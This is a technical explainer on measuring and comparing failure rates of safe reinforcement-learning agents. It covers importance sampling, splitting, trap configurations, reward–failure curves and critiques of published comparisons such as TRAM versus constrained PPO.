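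For hazards, r can be 1 − s, the chance that the episode would have passed without a failure. Suppose the old policy crosses the corridor trap once per episode, the new one never does, and ξ stays at 1. With exposure scores, the value grows by 5% per pair and passes 20 after 62 pairs. With failure counts, the value doubles each time the old policy fails, so passing 20 takes five failures, or 100 pairs on average. If the evaluator knows beforehand that no episode can contain more than one exposure, they can divide all the scores s by 0.05 and still keep them between 0 and 1. The value then doubles with every pair and passes 20 after five pairs.

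These sequential tests compare two trained policies, so even if a test of one agent from each method stops early with a clear result, it doesn't show which method is better.

### Very rare failures

Exposure scores help when failures are rare because the trap seldom triggers, but they don't help much when exposures are rare too, or when a failure needs an unusual chain of events. Suppose a robot takes three steps along a ledge, slips on each with probability 0.05, and falls only if it slips on all three. The chance of a fall is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 800,000 ordinary episodes. Here multiplication gives the answer directly, but in a realistic simulator the link between slips and falls is too complicated for that.

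**Importance sampling** makes rare events common and corrects the estimate for the change. The evaluator raises the chance of a slip from 0.05 to 0.5, so the robot falls in 12.5% of episodes. This makes three slips 1,000 times more likely, so each fall counts as 0.001 of a failure. The average is 0.125 × 0.001 = 0.000125, which matches the true failure rate, and about 700 episodes give the same 10% error.

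The method can give a wrong estimate with a small apparent error if the evaluator has raised the odds of the wrong events. Suppose the controller also has a fault that makes the robot walk off the ledge in one of every 1,000 episodes without a slip. Under normal conditions, 86% of episodes are slip-free, so the true failure rate is nearly eight times the first estimate. When the slip probability is raised to 0.5, only 12.5% of episodes are slip-free, and 700 episodes have a 92% chance of missing the fault. If they miss it, the estimate would still appear to have an error of about 10%. Running a separate set of episodes at the normal slip probability is a useful check.

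Long episodes cause another problem, because the correction multiplies over every step with changed odds. If the evaluator doubles the slip chance from 0.05 to 0.1 on all 500 steps of an episode, the correction factors average 1 but have a variance of about 890,000. A handful of episodes would then dominate the estimate. Changing the odds only near the ledge avoids most of this problem.

**Splitting** keeps the slip probabilities unchanged and restarts the simulator from states in which the robot has already slipped. The evaluator runs 5,700 episodes up to the first step on the ledge and saves the roughly 285 states in which the robot slipped. The evaluator then runs 5,700 attempts at the second step from copies of those states, and 5,700 attempts at the third from copies of the states in which the robot slipped twice. Multiplying the three slip rates estimates the chance of a fall, with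 an error of about 10%, from 17,100 short simulations.

Splitting needs a simulator that can save and restore the full state, including the agent's memory, and a good measure of how close the agent is to failing. If the evaluator measures this by counting slips, the robot with the faulty controller never reaches the second stage, and the estimate misses its falls. Runs copied from the same saved state are also correlated, so a few unusual earlier states can account for most of the final failures.

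**Adversarial search** looks for starting states, layouts or disturbances that make the agent fail. It can find a fault much sooner than random testing, but the share of failures among the cases it finds is not a failure rate, because those cases were selected for being dangerous. If the search finds no failures, it may have missed the conditions that cause them.

In a related approach, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) generates states that a lenient safety boundary accepts and a strict one rejects, then trains the agent further on them. On a four-legged robot task, this lowered the two bounds on the chance of a violation from 11% and 41% to 9% and 18%, which are still too wide to show whether an agent fails in 0.1% of episodes. The longer version, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately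 Safe Guarantees*, assumes that sampled trajectories represent those the agent will meet in deployment. Deliberately difficult states do not meet this assumption, so an evaluator can use them to find faults and repair the agent, but has to measure the repaired agent's failure rate on newly drawn episodes, or on importance-sampled ones with the proper correction.

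## Comparing methods tested under different risk settings

A failure rate applies only to the risk configuration in which it was measured, no matter how many episodes the evaluator runs. Even on the same map, agents in two papers can have different reasons to avoid the hazards. Feng and colleagues tested the same methods in Four-Room with two kinds of trap, and the method that was safest with one kind had no clear advantage with the other.

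Feng, Zhang and colleagues' method, SFT-CoP, limits the expected cost. They compared it with several methods, including RaSFQL, a risk-averse successor-feature learner by Gimelfarb and colleagues that penalises variable returns. In the main tests, a guaranteed cost of 0.1 per step replaced the original 5% chance of losing 2. SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures in these tests, and RaSFQL did not avoid the objects in the dangerous rooms. In *Supplementary Material*, they also ran the methods with the original random traps, and SFT-CoP and RaSFQL were about equally safe.

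The kind of trap probably explains much of this. A trap that always gives a penalty of 0.1 adds no variance to the return, so RaSFQL's only incentive to avoid it is the small penalty itself.

The two tests also count failures differently. The main tests count exposures, while the random-trap tests count activations, which accounts for most of the drop in Four-Room's failure axis from 150,000 to 6,000. The last labelled mark for unsafe reward is 30,000 in both tests, which suggests that the least cautious agents used the dangerous rooms about equally. These axis readings give only a rough height for the tallest curve.

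In Reacher, the last axis mark for failures falls from 125,000 to 2,000, about 62-fold, when the harm is random. Counting activations instead of exposures would explain a 29-fold drop, since the hazards fire on 3.5% of exposures. The last axis mark for unsafe reward also halves, from 100,000 to 50,000, so the agents may have spent less time in the hazards. Dividing activations by p, the probability that a hazard fires, corrects for the change in counting and leaves any change in behaviour visible.

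### Equal average cost is not equal risk

Suppose an agent spends four steps per episode in a hazard, and the designer chooses the penalty c so that c × p is always 0.1. If activations are independent and the episode continues after each one, the results are:

| p | c | Mean cost | Failures per 1,000 episodes | Episodes with any failure | Variance of cost | CVaR of cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
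| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4,000 | 100% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.4 | 200 | 18.5% | 0.76 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.4 | 40 | 3.9% | 3.96 | 4.0 |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows. Its failure count falls 100-fold from top to bottom, while the average cost of its worst episodes rises tenfold.

Whether an agent takes the hazardous route under these four exposures depends on its method. Suppose the hazardous route brings 1 more reward than the safe route before penalties. A risk-neutral agent takes it in every row, for an average gain of 0.6. An agent with an expected-cost limit of 0.05 refuses it in every row. RaSFQL scores a route by its mean return plus β/2 times the variance. With β = −2, the value used in both studies (Feng and colleagues write it as 2), the hazardous route scores 0.6 above the safe route at p = 1, but 0.16 below it at p = 0.05 and 3.36 below it at p = 0.01. The RaSFQL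 agent therefore takes the hazardous route when the cost is certain but avoids it at these two lower probabilities.

Replacing the random trap with a guaranteed cost doesn't change the problem for an agent with a cost limit, but it removes the variance-averse agent's reason for caution. The main tests are informative about hazards that do steady, minor damage, such as motor wear, but they are poor evidence of how RaSFQL handles the rare accidents it was designed for.

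A certain cost also makes the hazard easier to learn, because the agent receives it on the first exposure.

The gap widens when an activation ends the episode. Suppose the agent still has 10 reward to collect after the hazard. At p = 0.05, it has an 18.5% chance of an activation, in which case it receives the penalty of 2 and loses the remaining 10. Its expected loss is 0.185 × 12, or about 2.2, instead of 0.4. The average penalty alone falls slightly, to 0.37, because only one activation can occur. A guaranteed penalty at each exposure would have to be about 0.56 to match the loss of 2.2 without ending the episode, and this figure would change with the reward still to come.

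The original Four-Room traps end the episode. With the goal reward of 2 that Feng and colleagues used, an agent that activated a trap just before the goal would lose 4, made up of the penalty of 2 and the missed goal reward. That averages 0.2 per exposure. Their certain deduction of 0.1 replaces only the penalty, not the missed reward.

### Other differences to check

The trap is one of several differences between the original experiments and the later ones:

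| Setting | Gimelfarb and colleagues | Feng and colleagues, main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Four-Room trap | 5% chance of losing 2; episode ends | certain cost of 0.1 per step |
| Four-Room goal reward | 1 | 2 |
| Steps per Four-Room task | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Reacher hazard | 3.5% chance of losing 3 | certain cost of 0.1 per step |
| Steps per Reacher task | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs | 30 in Four-Room, 10 in Reacher | 10 |
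| Spread reported | standard error | standard deviation |

A larger goal reward can make agents more or less cautious, depending on whether the episode continues after a hazard activates. If it continues, a larger reward encourages shortcuts through the hazard, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. Agents have a reason to be more cautious when an activation ends the episode, because they would miss out on a larger reward.

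A short step budget penalises methods that learn slowly. Feng and colleagues found that CPO, which learns each task from scratch, needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy in Reacher. Its failures within 100,000 steps therefore reflect how slowly it learns, and a longer test could change the ranking.

The standard deviation of results from 30 runs is 5.5 times their standard error. Comparing the shaded bands in the two papers directly would therefore make the later results look much noisier, even if the agents varied equally. The number of runs also limits how small a difference either study can detect.

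Evaluators should report which version of a variance-averse baseline they ran, because a poor variance estimate makes the baseline easier to beat. Gimelfarb and colleagues found variance difficult to estimate with deep networks, so they used C51 for Reacher. Feng and colleagues describe their agents for continuous tasks as deep Q-networks.

In Four-Room, Feng and colleagues gave SFT-CoP a threshold of −0.000005. At a cost of 0.1 per exposure, this permits only one exposure in 20,000 episodes, ignoring discounting. They ran RaSFQL with the original study's value of β, which lets the agent accept some risk for enough reward. This difference in risk tolerance could explain part of the difference in failures.

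### Comparing whole reward–failure curves

Feng and colleagues also varied SFT-CoP's threshold. At 0.1 per exposure, the loosest value, −0.05, permits one exposure every 2 episodes, and the next two, −0.01 and −0.001, permit one every 10 and one every 100. The strictest is the one used in the main tests. As expected, tighter thresholds led to fewer failures.

Any of these four agents could have represented SFT-CoP in the comparison with RaSFQL. Also, no setting of β corresponds to a given threshold, because β multiplies a variance and the threshold limits an expected cost. The evaluator can avoid choosing a single setting for each method by running it at several and plotting reward against failures. Each setting gives one point on the method's reward–failure curve.

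In this invented example, both methods face the same hazards:

| Setting | A: failures per 1,000 episodes | A: reward | B: failures per 1,000 episodes | B: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | 30 | 75 |
| Loose | 60 | 95 | 80 | 90 |

The full curves show that A is better than B. A user who tolerates 30 failures per 1,000 episodes can run A's medium policy in three-quarters of episodes and its loose policy in the rest, which gives 30 failures on average and a reward of 83.75, against 75 for B. If one paper published only A's loose setting and another only B's medium setting, readers would miss this, because B would seem to halve the failures for a moderate loss of reward.

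Mixing policies in this way lets the evaluator draw straight lines between neighbouring points. The lines describe averages, so they are valid for reward, failures and expected cost but not for CVaR. If the curves of two methods cross, neither is better overall, but the evaluator can report which one earns more reward at each failure rate.

The points should come from frozen policies. Feng and colleagues measured their threshold sweep during training, when random exploration adds failures at every threshold and can make the differences between settings harder to see.

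A fair comparison also requires equal tuning effort for both methods. Feng and colleagues published four thresholds for SFT-CoP and one value of β for RaSFQL. If an evaluator tries 20 settings for a new method and two for the other, the new method's curve will tend to look better just because there were more settings to choose from. Choosing the settings on one group of tasks and testing them on another removes this advantage.

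A reward–failure curve applies to only one risk configuration. In the earlier example with four exposures, lowering p from 1 to 0.05 would change the route RaSFQL chooses but not the route chosen by an agent with a cost limit. The evaluator therefore needs a separate plot for each configuration, preferably with exposures on the failure axis so that the plots share a unit.

### When the risk changes after training

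So far, each method has been trained and tested under the same risk setting. A robot may also meet a floor that is more slippery than the one in its simulator, or a hazard that nobody marked during training. Published tests that seem to address such mismatches differ in what they change and in what the agent learns about the change.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent that learns its own penalty for entering unsafe states. The agent was tested in a small grid where it starts next to lava and a random action sometimes replaces the one it chose. Failures rose with the probability of such a slip, which was set to three values from 0 to 0.5. In a second task, where a simulated robot steers around one large hazard, more slipping had little effect on failures.

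The grid agent learned a new penalty and policy at each slip probability, so the results show how well it learns in each environment. They don't show how a trained policy performs when the floor becomes more slippery. To test that, an evaluator would train the agent at one slip probability, freeze the policy and run it at the others.

Some of the extra failures were also unavoidable. If the grid has four equally likely random moves, an agent beside the lava at a slip probability of 0.5 has a 12.5% chance of sliding in on its first step, even if it chooses the best action. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore define a safe policy as one that minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state, though that minimum may be well above zero. In a small grid, the evaluator can calculate the minimum and report how far each agent exceeds it.

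Changing the slip probability can also make a baseline's settings unsuitable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the penalty needed for a safe policy grows as the agent's actions have less influence on where it ends up. They call this influence controllability, and it appears in the denominator of their formula for the penalty. In their four-state example, controllability falls from 1 to 0.5 when the chance of an unintended move rises from 0 to 0.25, which by itself doubles the required penalty. A baseline's penalty tuned at a low slip probability would then be too small at a higher one, and some of the baseline's failures would come from the old setting.

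In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) trained a planning agent in one simulator and tested it in a slightly different world. In the test world, eight windy squares along the top of a grid push the agent down with probability 0.3, and a path along them can end in an unsafe square. In the training simulator, this probability was 0.25. The C-MCTS agent, which learned to predict costs from that simulator, kept to the two right-hand columns and had no violations. The baseline, CC-MCP, used both the windy route and the safe one, and had violations.

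The baseline, CC-MCP, failed because it had worse information about costs. It estimated them with a fast planning model that ignored the wind, while C-MCTS had learned them from a nearly accurate simulator. A lack of computation does not explain the failures, since CC-MCP had about a million planning iterations and C-MCTS had 512. Parthasarathy and colleagues justify the difference in information by assuming that the better simulator is too slow to use for planning during deployment. Under that assumption, the test shows the value of learning costs beforehand, but it does not compare how the two methods cope with the same modeling error.

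The test also can't show whether C-MCTS is sensitive to the gap between 0.25 in the simulator and 0.3 in the real world. The cost limit was zero, so any noticeable wind ruled out the windy route. A limit between the two values, such as 0.27, would make the test more demanding. If a route had one windy square above an unsafe one, an agent with that limit would accept it in the simulator and exceed the limit in the real world.

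In a second experiment, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained agents to collect rocks in a simulator that overstated their sensor's accuracy. The agents were safer when the overstatement was at most 11.7% than when it was as high as 32.5%, because training with the larger error led them to trust the sensor too much. Measuring how quickly safety declines as the error grows requires testing several sizes of error, as this experiment did.

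**A hazard revealed at deployment.** Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *TRAM*, study agents that learn about a hazard only after training has finished. The paper first appeared in 2024, but the current version cites work from 2026. TRAM keeps a library of policies trained without regard to risk. When someone specifies a new hazard, it estimates a risk ρ for each policy and scores each action by

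$$S_j(s,a) = Q_j(s,a) - c\,\rho_j,$$

where Q_j is the return that policy j would earn on the new task after taking action a in state s, and c is a weight for caution, not a penalty per activation. The agent takes the action with the highest score under any policy. It can switch policies at every step without further training.

In a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, Chehade and colleagues placed a circular barrier on the diagonal leading to the goal and ran 1,000 episodes. The share of episodes that hit the barrier fell from 50.2% to 20.9%. This difference is about 14 times its standard error, so random variation between episodes can't explain it. However, all the methods drew on a single library of policies. In Reacher, the failure rate across 100 tests fell from 85% to 26%, but the arm finished slightly farther from its target.

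A variance-averse baseline improved only modestly in the navigation task. Chehade and colleagues point out that when movement and rewards are predictable, the variance of the return can be zero even on a path through a danger zone. Because the barrier does not activate at random, this baseline had the same disadvantage that RaSFQL had in Feng and colleagues' main tests.

A further experiment compares TRAM with an agent that did train on the new hazard. Chehade and colleagues moved the goal and trained a constrained version of PPO on the task for 750,000 steps, with a target of hitting the barrier in 10% of episodes:

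| Method | Reaches the goal | Hits the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 0.997 | 0.240 |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 0.630 | 0.360 |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 0.366 | 0.290 |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 0.102 | 0.086 |

PPO missed its safety target but beat the first two versions of TRAM on both measures. The most cautious version of TRAM hit the barrier least. Chehade and colleagues conclude that the methods occupy different operating points and that neither dominates.

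The mixing argument favours PPO more strongly. Suppose an operator runs PPO in 36% of episodes and leaves the robot parked in the rest. If a parked robot never touches the barrier, this mixture has the same hit rate as TRAM's most cautious version, 0.086, but reaches the goal in about 36% of episodes instead of 10%. TRAM's advantage in this test is that it needs no training for the new task, whereas PPO needed about 40 minutes.

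TRAM still needs information about the new barrier. Chehade and colleagues tested each of the 39 policies in its library to measure how often it collided with the barrier. These collisions are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot they should be counted as failures, as should PPO's collisions during training.

The results also show why evaluators should match methods by outcome rather than by setting. One variant of TRAM chooses a single policy for the whole episode, and its useful values of the setting c were between 0 and 2. The usual version chooses again at every step, and its useful values in the same test were above 10,000, so comparing the two at c = 2 would be meaningless. When matched by outcome, the step-by-step version reached the goal in 72% of episodes and hit the barrier in 22%, while the closest single policy reached the goal in 46% and hit the barrier in 29%.

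### Leaving a method out

Chehade and colleagues included a baseline modelled on SFT-CoP in their first navigation test. They kept it in the chart of barrier hits but left it out of the CVaR chart, saying that it had stopped doing the task and no longer offered a valid trade-off between reward and risk. They then described TRAM as matching the lowest CVaR "among valid methods".

The omission is reasonable because an agent that does nothing can look safest when judged on exposure alone. However, the paper doesn't state the minimum success rate a method needs to count as valid, so readers can't tell whether TRAM would have met it at every setting. In the later experiment, a minimum of 50% would have excluded two of TRAM's three versions.

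The collapse may also come from the way the baseline was built. It is a one-step imitation of SFT-CoP, and the reference list omits the paper by Feng and colleagues. The original method keeps re-estimating its penalty multiplier as it acts, and Feng and colleagues found that estimating it less often led to more failures. The result is therefore weak evidence about SFT-CoP itself. Running the imitation at several settings would have shown whether any of them were useful.

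Excluding results below a minimum task performance is fair if the evaluator sets the minimum before the test, applies it to every method at every setting, and still publishes the excluded results. Plotting reward against failures usually makes exclusion unnecessary. The plot shows that an agent that has stopped doing the task has few failures but almost no reward, so readers won't mistake it for the best method.

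### Normalised costs and converted budgets

Evaluators often divide costs by a reference value to put different tasks on one scale. When the reference is the budget, a score below 1 means the agent stayed within it. But equal scores can represent very different behaviour if one budget counts exposures and the other counts activations. With a budget of 25 and p = 0.05, a score of 1 means 25 exposures if the budget counts exposures, and about 500 if it counts activations.

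A score measured relative to another agent depends on how unsafe that agent was. An agent that hits a barrier in 20% of episodes scores 0.4 against a baseline that hits it in 50%, and 0.8 against one that hits it in 25%. Chehade and colleagues scaled their CVaR results by a risk-neutral baseline and say they did so only to make the chart easier to read. The unscaled costs should accompany any such chart.

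Changing a task can also make its budget ineffective. A budget of 25 is common in Safety Gym tasks, where an agent can incur many costs in one episode. For one test, Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed such a task so that any collision ended the episode. If each collision costs 1, an episode can then cost at most 1, so a budget of 25 would never restrict the agent. They set the limit for the constrained baselines to 0, which they report was the best value they found.

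Some methods need a limit in a different form from the one the benchmark provides. Milosevic and colleagues, whose 2026 method weights rewards by a survival probability, converted Safety Gymnasium's budget d into a threshold for each step:

$$\text{threshold per step} = d(1-\gamma).$$

A constant cost at this level has a discounted total of d over an endless episode. With d = 25 and γ = 0.99, a common choice, the threshold is 0.25. The two limits agree for that constant cost but not in general:

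| Costs in a 1,000-step episode | Total cost | Within 0.25 on every step? | Within a total of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on a single step | 1 | no | yes |
| 0.2 on every step | 200 | yes | no |

A survival score can also fail to reflect large total costs. In the method's usual form, a total cost G reduces the chance of survival to e^(−λG), where λ sets how severe each unit of cost is. With λ = 0.1, an agent with a cost of 5 in every episode has a survival score of 0.607. An agent with no cost in 60.7% of episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the others has almost exactly the same score, but its average cost is 393 rather than 5. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the average cost can grow without limit while the score stays fixed. They also show that the two measures agree when costs follow a particular exponential pattern, and identify one task, CarButton, where costs clearly don't follow it.

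Their evaluation handles the mismatch well by first checking each method against the benchmark's original cost limit and then comparing reward among the methods that meet it. The result can still depend on the number of training steps and the variation between runs. On PointGoal, neither of their methods met the limit after one million steps. After three million, one had an average cost of 23.3, just below the limit of 25, but with a spread of 11.4, so some of the trained agents probably exceeded it.

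They also summarise cost across tasks with the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes a typical result easier to see but can remove the dangerous ones. If 20% of runs have a cost of 200 and the rest have a cost of 10, the interquartile mean is 10, while the ordinary mean is 48.

### A procedure for comparing methods

1. Write down the risk configuration behind each published result, including what happens after an activation and how much reward is usually still to come.
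2. Convert the failures to exposures per episode. If a paper gives only activations and p is known, divide by p.
3. If one method comes from a test with certain costs and the other from a test with random harm, run both methods in both tests. Keep the map, goal reward, step budget and number of runs the same.
4. Set a minimum level of task performance.
5. Give each method the same number of caution settings and the same tuning budget, and choose the settings on tasks that are not part of the final test.
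6. Freeze the policies and plot reward against exposures for each risk configuration. Compare methods at equal exposure or at equal reward.
7. Change one part of the risk, such as p, and test the frozen policies again. Record what each method knew about the change.
8. Report original costs beside any normalised ones, and keep excluded methods in the results.

An evaluator who can't rerun the methods can still convert the published counts and list the remaining differences. A ranking is worth reporting only if those differences are too small to reverse it or if they favour the lower-ranked method.

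The table below shows what to report, with the comparison of TRAM and constrained PPO as the example.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | probability, penalty, place, size, visibility | fixed circle of radius 0.18 centred at (0.245, 0.245); every entry counts |
| After a failure | whether the episode continues, and the reward at stake | not stated |
| Unit of failure | exposures, activations or episodes | episodes that enter the barrier |
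| Knowledge of the hazard | training or measurements before the test | PPO trained on it for 750,000 steps; 39 TRAM policies ran against it |
| Caution settings | every value tested and how it was chosen | PPO: one target, 10%; TRAM: three values of c |
| Task performance | success or reward at each setting | PPO: 0.997; TRAM: 0.630, 0.366, 0.102 |
| Harm | failures at each setting, before normalising | PPO: 0.240; TRAM: 0.360, 0.290, 0.086 |
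| Size of the test | training runs, tasks and episodes | one PPO run, one TRAM library; 300 episodes per evaluation, with three evaluations for each TRAM setting |
| Exclusions | the rule, and the results left out | none in this comparison |
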